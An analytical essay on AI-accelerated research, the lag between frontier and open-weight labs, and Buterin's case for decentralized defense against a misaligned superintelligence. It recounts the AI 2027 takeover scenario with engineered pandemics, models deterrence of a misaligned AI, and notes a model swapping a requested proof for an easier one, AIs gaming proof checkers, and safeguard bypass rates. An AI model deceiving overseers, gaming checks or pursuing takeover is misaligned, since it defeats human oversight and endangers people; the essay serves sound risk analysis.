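AI already does much of the work inside AI companies. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic based the second estimate on ratings by its own models.

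If AI does 26% of the work without taking up any human time, and people move to the remaining 74%, they can get only about 35% more done. AI also helps with the other tasks, so the true gain in labor is probably larger, but the supply of chips limits how much that gain speeds up progress.

Google DeepMind's experience is consistent with this. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed a new model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in late November. He was probably using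 the term for any AI help in building AI, which is compatible with a steady pace, though it is possible that a lot changed in a few weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to increase research effort to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 raises a model's score by 6.5 points, and they assume that such a gain takes 2.7 times the research effort. A model that scores 6.5 points higher would therefore have to multiply research effort by at least 2.7, which is roughly 15% for each point.

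The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the best Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025. If AI made no difference at the start of that period, productivity grew by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point is rising, which an average over 16 points would hide. If productivity had gone from twice to four times the original level over the last five points, the recent rate would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold.

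It is also unclear how much a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require staff to be about 40 times as productive, or about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about five times as productive would be enough. If every doubling of research labor has the same proportional effect, each one speeds up progress by about 14% on Anthropic's estimate and about 35% on Redwood's. Much of the disagreement is therefore again about how tightly compute limits progress.

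Surveys are a poor way to settle such questions, partly because people may count code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a small randomized experiment instead, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large difference for models released a few months apart, but it comes from a single task with a clear measure of success, the kind of task where AI should help most.

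Capability scores have jumped at least once. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. They then rose 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the new trend. Mythos Preview may have been much larger than its predecessors, in which case the jump came from compute and the faster rise might not continue.

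Forecasts have also changed, though they concern different events. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, since an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress. The length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from this trend and find that AI could be automating research projects of several months by mid-2028.

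### Smooth progress and sudden results

An explosion might also be brief or uneven across fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that can improve only some of the algorithms used to train a model. If those algorithms account for half of the computation, making them infinitely efficient would only halve the total. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the rest. They also think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in fields where AI can check its own answers quickly, such as mathematics and software, than in fields where answers are harder to check.

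Computer security is partly a field of this kind, and defensive accelerationism needs defenders to keep up in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can break into simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The average rose only moderately, but a company under attack would face some successful break-ins instead of none.

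Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and can't retry, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. That rises to 19% if its chance at each step is 95%, and to 72% if it is 99%. Real attackers can retry and change their plans, but they too may almost always fail until their reliability passes a certain level, and then almost always succeed.

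AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that was 12 out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra in September.

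The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the attackers more initial access than intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on the same network.

Other tests of the same two generations show a large improvement, but not a jump from complete failure to complete success. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular had the models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%, but neither solved any in the top category. In a separate test of complete attacks, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

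AI's cyber capability was already improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months, and later models beat even the faster trend. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had still expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

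## How close behind the leader are other AI developers?

On public tests in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close to level, and the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind. But these tests mostly compare released models. The gap between what the leading companies run internally and what everyone else can use may be larger.

### The leading companies

At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157, and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best model on general release, scored 156. Meta was close behind with 155. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, gives each score a margin of error of several points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored higher than the model OpenAI released two weeks earlier, but OpenAI regained the lead two weeks later.

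The leading models were still close together in September. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the September 1 ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. The four best models were all closed, meaning that their developers had not published the weights. The best open-weight model came fifth, three points behind the leader.

### Chinese and open-weight models

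Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are largely the same. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high until the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because nobody had published a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

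Most other estimates of the gap are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) benchmarked DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released in June, as about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber skills, it matched an Anthropic model from four months earlier. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, became the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and Barry compared it with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table adds two more results from Epoch AI, one from a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

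| Date (2026) | Source | Ability tested | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| July | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| September | Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open-weight models | 4.4 |
| September | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | Open-weight models | 7 |
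| October | Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| December | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

At the current pace, these lags amount to roughly one or two doublings in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the trailing models can. With the three-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, the ratio would be 2.8. If task length doubled every month, it would be 21.

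There are signs that each month of lag now means a larger gap in capability. In Raschka's figures, the best closed model had reached about 323 points in June, 337 at the start of September and 368 by December 3, so the leaders gained roughly 14 points in the first three months and 31 in the next three. On the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was three points behind in September, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in December. Some of that change may come from the index itself, since Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions.

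### Why the real lead may be larger

Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because developers can train for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimated that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. *GLM-5.3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, notes that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. Z.ai has an additional reason to want high scores, because they affect its share price.

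The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, show how much the choice of test matters. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A day after the announcement, Axios published an article headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American governments' AI institutes then tested Kimi K3 on hacking. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was the best open-weight model so far but well behind the leading American ones, and it failed the hardest levels of a test of whether AI can turn a known security flaw into a working attack.

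A more important omission is unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But there is also public evidence for the claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

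If the leader waits longer than the follower before releasing a model, its real lead is larger than the gap between their release dates. Suppose Anthropic kept a model for five months before releasing it, and Moonshot released an equally capable model three months after that, having kept it for one month. The public lag would be three months, but Moonshot would have built its model seven months after Anthropic. Outsiders don't know how long each company waits.

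It is also hard to tell how close Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models are to each other. In early December, both companies announced that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. This suggests that neither is alone at the frontier, though one could still be several months ahead. Commenting on the news in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that some AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. However, that lead is a problem if the danger comes from one of those companies' own models.

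### What defenders can use

The gap that matters most for d/acc is between the strongest AI that exists, released or not, and the strongest AI that defenders can use. A misaligned AI could well be a company's newest internal model, while a hospital or power company would have to defend itself with a released one.

Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models prevented them from helping, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about half a year behind OpenAI's public models, which would put it further behind the unreleased ones. It was still useful, but a defender's access to AI can depend on a developer's rules as well as on what the developer has released.

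In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which attackers could bypass those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The UK's AISI describes the interval between the two models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

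A long lag between the leading models and open-weight ones helps defenders with special access to the leading models protect against human criminals. It helps them much less against a misaligned model inside the leading company, because they would have to rely on that same model or use a weaker one. Defenders without special access would want the lag to be short.

Employees at both companies are also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. If every leading company did so but kept training new ones, outsiders would depend on whatever the companies behind them chose to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It could also make an accident harder for outside defenders to contain.

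### What keeps followers close

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with much less compute stay within months of the frontier.

Published research helps followers catch up, and even a product announcement can show them that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. But the leaders can read their followers' papers and hire their staff too. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic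 earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Distillation favors the follower more clearly. The follower asks a rival's stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this could reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, though probably not by ten. Distillation may not take much data. People have distilled one reasoning model with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

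People disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. But Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation explains at most a small part of the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it attributes to good work on data, algorithms and training. If that is right, cutting off access to American models would slow Moonshot less than many people expect.

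A rival could close the gap quickly by stealing the leader's weights. It would have the leader's model immediately, although it would still need chips to run it. Open weights narrow the gap legally, because every developer can start from the best published model, but this depends on a few companies continuing to publish. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open weights, has moved toward closed releases, while Amazon published Ergo in December.

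### What lets leaders pull away

More compute lets a company run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. Epoch AI concluded in April that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall. It expected US export controls on chips to keep the gap between American and Chinese developers from narrowing much for two or three years, and quoted the head of Zhipu AI as saying the gap might be widening. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

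So far, developers with less compute have trailed the leader by months rather than years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average open-weight lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is now 93 days behind. The forces that help followers have kept the gap roughly constant but haven't closed it.

Secrecy weakens most of those forces. A company that withholds its best model gives rivals nothing to distill and no proof that a new method works. Closed developers may also gain from training directly on user feedback, which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests could be the first clear technical area where they dominate. Finally, a company with better models and more chips can put more and better AI labor into researching its next model, and it doesn't have to sell that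 labor to anyone.

### What a software explosion would change

A software-only intelligence explosion would make in-house AI labor far more important. Having ten times as many chips as a rival doesn't give a developer ten times the research workforce while humans do most of the research, but it would once AIs do the research, if both developers had identical software. The follower couldn't build chips fast enough to close the gap.

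Secrecy would become more effective too, because fewer humans would know the secrets and a company would have little reason to publish discoveries that might be obsolete in a week. Imitation would be too slow to keep up. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, the seven months it took to reproduce AlphaFold 2 would be equivalent to almost six years at today's rate. Even a follower that learned of a discovery instantly might need months to train a new model with it.

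Stealing a model would help followers more than it does now, because one stolen model could save them years of work. Distillation would also help them more if the leader kept selling access to its best models. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would soon fall behind again unless it could steal each new model as well.

The company that starts with the best model might not benefit most. Epoch AI estimates cited by PodRocket give Google about 25% of AI compute, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%. If Google and Anthropic both devoted all their chips to research, Anthropic would need software about four times as efficient as Google's to run as many equally good AI researchers. Google needs much of its hardware for other products, but it could reassign some of it in an emergency.

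### Developers and independent defenders

Nine developers have released models at or within about eight months of the public frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. That is encouraging, but fewer independent actors could run such AI on a large scale for defense. By the estimates above, four American companies, all under the legal authority of the US government, have about 53% of AI compute, and each has far more than any Chinese developer.

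Releasing a model's weights lets many smaller actors run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, just loading it takes the memory of 35 H100 chips. A village clinic couldn't afford that, but a large hospital network, a university or almost any government could. Others can rent the model from a hosting company or wait for a smaller one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

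A few copies of an AI are enough to look for flaws in a hospital's software, but not to compete with a leader that runs millions. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers. If that takes 11% of the world's AI compute, an organization with 0.01% could use equally good AI to do the work of about 18,000. That would be a very large security team by today's standards, but the leader's workforce would be about 1,100 times larger.

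These smaller actors are also less independent than they look if they all run the same model. Z.ai acknowledges that it can't control what people do with GLM-5.3 once its weights are public, so no company or government could take it away from defenders. But any hidden flaw would be in every copy, and an attacker that found it could exploit it against all these actors at once.

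## What can decentralized defense achieve when rivals keep pace?

If several developers stay near the frontier, decentralized defense could probably make it much harder for a misaligned AI to kill everyone quickly, but it would not guarantee that humans would win. In his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin sets the more modest goal of making any attack so likely to fail, at least partly, that the AI never attempts one.

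Buterin's reply focuses on the ending in which everyone dies. In the passage he quotes, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until the remaining humans get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. Once almost everyone carries them, it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

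For the sake of argument, Buterin accepts the scenario's timeline and its assumption that superintelligence is dangerous. He objects that only one side seems to benefit from the new technology. The scenario includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, yet people in 2030 have roughly the same defenses as in 2025. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

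### Stopping an engineered pandemic

Buterin's biological defense combines three kinds of protection that people were already developing in 2025. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light clean the air. Continuous testing lets people find out within hours that they have caught something, and picks up unfamiliar viruses in the environment. Standard PCR tests can't detect unfamiliar viruses because they look for known genetic sequences. New treatments strengthen the immune system against infections in general.

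He suggested that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the respiratory immune system by a factor of 1.5. He estimated that together they would cut it by perhaps a factor of 10 to 20, enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Together, the three factors cut transmission 18-fold, which is only just enough to stop measles. The basic reproduction number of measles, the average number of people each case infects in a population without immunity, is usually estimated at 12 to 18. Dividing by 18 leaves 0.67 to 1, and an outbreak dies out only if the number is below 1. A tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, would leave 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread among people without immunity.

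This calculation also assumes that everyone adopts all three measures. The table shows the results of partial adoption, assuming that each measure works fully where people have adopted it and does nothing elsewhere, and that gaps in coverage fall at random.

| Coverage of each measure | Combined reduction | People each measles case infects | People each case infects if the basic number is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
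| 100% | 18 times | 0.67–1.0 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.1–1.6 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 1.6–2.5 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 4.2–6.3 | 1.04 |

Measles is among the most contagious diseases, so these measures could stop many other diseases even with patchy coverage. But the gaps would probably cluster in the same places. A poor region might lack filters, testers and treatments, and the disease would spread there almost as fast as before.

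The measures may also overlap. If people who test positive stay home, more of the remaining transmission happens inside households, where filters in offices and schools do nothing. The combined reduction would then be smaller than 18 even with full adoption.

An AI would design its weapon with these defenses in mind. In the scenario, victims have no symptoms until the chemical spray, so they would quarantine only if their testers recognized the pathogen. If the testers missed it, the remaining measures would reduce transmission by a factor of 6, which is not enough to stop anything as contagious as measles. Buterin strongly doubts that such a weapon could reach the whole world unnoticed once real-time sequencing of viruses is widespread. He thinks sequencing would catch even separate agents that become dangerous only in combination.

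Even stopping all spread would not protect the people the attacking AI infects directly. If each case infects 0.67 others, every person infected in the initial release leads to about three cases in total. To reach almost everyone, the AI would have to expose about a third of humanity directly, which requires far more equipment than a dozen releases in major cities and is much harder to hide.

Because the scenario includes science-fiction technology, Buterin also imagines more speculative defenses: microscopic filters inside the nose and lungs, and a wearable device that prints and injects treatments as new infections or poisons appear. He admits that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life). But he thinks neither could produce a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see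 how defenders could match them.

A general weakness of this reasoning is that showing one plan would fail says little about the others. In the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan we can come up with. Clean air blocks a whole family of plans, including ones nobody has thought of, but not attacks that don't go through the air.

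*AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, partly agreed with Buterin. He expected reality to be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple and short. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike, but still thought humanity's situation would be grim once a deceptive superintelligence had won the trust of its developer and the US government.

### Making an attack too risky

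For Buterin's purposes, decentralized defense might only need to make a war messy. He concedes that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people do, but argues that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

Suppose an AI values complete control of the world at 100, its current position at 80, and its position after a failed attack at 0. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%, so defenses that work a quarter of the time would deter it. If it values its current position at only 30, the defenses have to work at least 70% of the time to deter it.

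Deterrence therefore works best against an AI that has a lot to lose. It works badly against one that expects its developer to shut it down or replace it, since such an AI gives up little by attacking. Deterrence also depends on how much a failed attack would hurt the AI. If an attack kills half of humanity and the survivors can't retaliate, the AI can try again. For deterrence to work, some survivors must know what happened and be strong enough to make the AI worse off.

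An AI that isn't in a hurry could instead wait until its chance of success is higher. Deterrence would then last only as long as the defenses kept improving about as fast as the AI did.

### Three preconditions

Buterin lists three conditions for all this to work on a scale larger than a small community of hobbyists. They draw in different ways on the two assumptions behind d/acc, enough time and a capable rival that the misaligned AI does not control:

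- **Local control of physical security.** Consensus-1 must not control every authority that protects people from pathogens and drones. This is mainly a matter of having independent rivals. Buterin thinks it could go either way, because governments will have to rebuild their security for the AI era. They might all come to depend on one company, such as Palantir, or they might combine local development with open-source technology.
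- **Defenses that an AI can't hack all at once.** This needs both assumptions. Defenders need time to find and repair flaws, and an AI good enough to recognize the flaws that the attacker would exploit.
- **An information system that no single AI controls.** If one AI could persuade everyone that defense was unnecessary, filters and secure software would never be built. People need independent AI advisers that are nearly as capable as the persuader, and they need time to adopt them.

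The conditions also depend on each other. Separate police forces in ten cities add little protection if they all run the same vulnerable software, and secure software doesn't help if officials willingly hand over the passwords.

### Resisting persuasion

Buterin wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A superintelligent persuader would then face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". His early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He would also like people to get information from many separate places, so he welcomes the fragmentation of social media.

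He admits that getting such an AI to everyone would be very difficult on the scenario's timeline. He suggests that a much smaller group might be enough if everything important happens within one election cycle. This group would include politicians, civil servants, and some programmers and other people at companies, many of whom already consult several AIs. That makes adoption easier, but a small group also gives a persuader fewer people to target.

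Kokotajlo pointed out a more basic problem. In the ending Buterin criticizes, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. An analyzer nearly as capable as the persuader would not help if it were also misaligned, and it might be worse than having no analyzer if people trusted it.

The same problem affects the whole strategy. Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could stop any particular attack if it prepared the right countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during an intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months. In late 2026, the leading American companies are close enough on public tests, but no one knows whether any of them could align a superintelligence.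 Several misaligned superintelligences might also cooperate against us.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, doubted that even a loyal AI could keep up in this contest. Responding to Buterin's 2023 essay, he worried that AI may inherently be better at manipulating people than at protecting them from manipulation. An AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error because it can observe whether the person complied. Defending a person is harder to define, because the defender has to distinguish manipulation from an honest argument that changes the person's mind, and no simple measurement does this.

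Dai's argument seems strongest for the kind of persuasion that matters most here, which is convincing people that they can safely trust a new AI with national defense. That claim is much harder to check than whether a web address is fraudulent or a payment is going to the wrong account. An analyzer can check those simpler facts, and Buterin's examples of existing tools mostly do this kind of checking. An honest adviser could at least present the case against trusting the AI, but a persuader only slightly better than the adviser might still win the argument.

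He worried that AI may concentrate the economy by default, because copies of a single AI can coordinate more easily than separate people or companies can. He also worried that AI may speed up science and technology more than philosophy and wisdom, because AI is easier to train in fields where it can check its answers against the truth. On this view, people would have to work against these tendencies to get the decentralized world that Buterin wants, and their efforts might not be enough.

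### Building defenses before they are needed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, raised a different objection, to some people's hope that defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI if AI improves gradually. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments hadn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in fast defenses against the next pandemic. He hadn't read Buterin's essay when he posted this, but the objection applies to it.

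Gradual progress gives people time to prepare, but it may not give them a reason to. Buterin's 2023 essay cited smog, acid rain and the ozone hole as problems that people had solved, but all three had been visible for years by then. Society usually responds after damage has occurred, and it may not get a second chance after an attack by a superintelligence.

Computer security is a partial exception, since selected defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws months before an open-weight model had similar abilities. But the incentives in computer security are unusually good, because a bank that repairs its software protects its own money. A software company can also send a repair to millions of computers overnight. By contrast, a school that pays for better ventilation mostly protects other people, and workers have to visit the building to install it.

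Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens Buterin's proposals for biological defense more than his proposals for computer defense. It shows that people probably won't build air filters in time unless a government or a philanthropist pays for them before a disaster, but it doesn't show that they couldn't.

### What happened to computer security in 2026

Computer security is the best available test of d/acc under favorable conditions, because many companies, governments and individuals have access to strong AI for both attack and defense. Buterin argued in 2025 that computer security will eventually favor the defender, although many professionals regard real security as a lost cause. A bug finder is very dangerous if only the attacker has it, but if everyone has one, software developers can use it to fix flaws before releasing their code.

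The following May, Buterin (2026) developed this view in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, where he calls AI bug-finding a severe but temporary challenge and says defenders will be better off afterward than they were before AI. He was answering people who think defenders will always have to outspend attackers on AI to secure a system.

The disagreement is about whether defenders can run out of flaws to repair. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and each full search with the best AI has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw. If the developer searches once, about ten flaws remain, and an attacker with the same AI is almost certain to find one. If the developer searches three times, the chance that any flaw remains is only about 10%, so the attacker will probably fail no matter how much it spends.

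But this works only if the developer's AI can recognize the same flaws as the attacker's. If five of the flaws are too subtle for it, more searches won't help, and an attacker with a better AI can exploit all five. New code also brings new flaws, so developers have to repeat the search with every release.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects a similar pattern. He predicted in September that the number of known vulnerabilities would keep rising as AI got better at finding them, then fall as few remained. He said nobody knows how high the number will go or how quickly it will come down. In the meantime, AI can work out the original flaw from a repair, so attackers can exploit it as soon as the update is public. Schneier agreed with Microsoft that the time available to install an update has shrunk to "immediately".

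Attackers benefited in the short run. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) reports that AI that finds flaws and writes attacks went from an interesting experiment to a practical tool in late 2025. Security researchers then began to see more attacks that exploit software flaws.

Some defenders are still optimistic. Buterin quotes Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and warned that dealing with the flaws AI finds may mean putting other work aside for a while. But Mozilla also thinks that the number of defects is limited and that developers will now be able to find them all. Smaller developers, with fewer people to spare, may have a harder time.

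Even when defenders find a flaw first, they can lose that advantage while people install the fix. Suppose a flaw affects many websites, and each day the owners of half the sites still vulnerable install the fix. A quarter of the sites are still exposed after two days, and about 3% after five. A better AI can write the fix faster, but each site's owner still has to install it.

OpenAI's newest models broke into the well-secured Zero Energy network, which suggests that installing every update may not be enough to stop the best AI. But nobody was actively defending that network, so the result doesn't show that a well-equipped defender would have lost.

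### Software with a proof of security

In September 2026, Buterin publicly disagreed with Liron Shapira, an investor and commentator on AI risk, who gave a 50% chance that Bitcoin's price would fall by at least half within two years because of AI. Crowdfund Insider (2026) reports that Buterin was quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and thought the main problem was the transition. He added that about 90% of his wealth already depended on this view. Haberler's *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt* (2026) reports that he repeated his case later that month, arguing that the technology used in attacks can also make software safer.

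His main hope is formal verification. A developer writes exactly what a program must do, along with a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. A separate program checks each step of the proof. People have been able to do this for decades, but few bothered because the proofs were so tedious to write. AI can now write both the code and the proof, often working for hours without supervision, and the user only has to read the statement the AI has proved.

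Verification could make d/acc less dependent on rivals keeping pace. A superintelligence may find bugs that a weaker AI's search missed, but a correct proof rules out a class of flaws however intelligent the attacker is. A hospital with last year's AI could in principle run software that next year's AI can't break into through those flaws.

Formal code verification is advancing quickly. TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026) describes AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs about compiled code, the form of a program that a computer runs. This matters because the compiler, which translates the developer's code into that form, could introduce a mistake that a proof about the original code would miss.

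Buterin expects AI to produce a lot of careless code, which he thinks is fine for unimportant tasks. He plans to keep a small "secure core", such as the central part of an operating system, and verify it thoroughly. Other programs would run in sandboxes, isolated environments that give each program only the permissions it needs. If one of these programs failed, the core would still protect the user's money and data.

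The same essay lists many ways verified software has gone wrong because the proof did not cover something that mattered. Researchers found errors in a verified compiler because its mathematical model left out a limit on the size of a number. A verified cryptography library produced different keys on some computers because nobody had finished the proofs for one part of the code. Even perfect software can leak a secret key through tiny changes in a chip's power use.

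Another difficulty is that the AI writing the proof may not be trustworthy. Buterin once caught a small model replacing the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. Thane Ruthenis, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, argued that a superintelligence could exploit errors in the checking program or write something that people would systematically misunderstand. Defenders can reduce this danger by using several independent checkers and short, readable statements, but nobody knows how to express "the AI has not secretly decided to harm us" mathematically.

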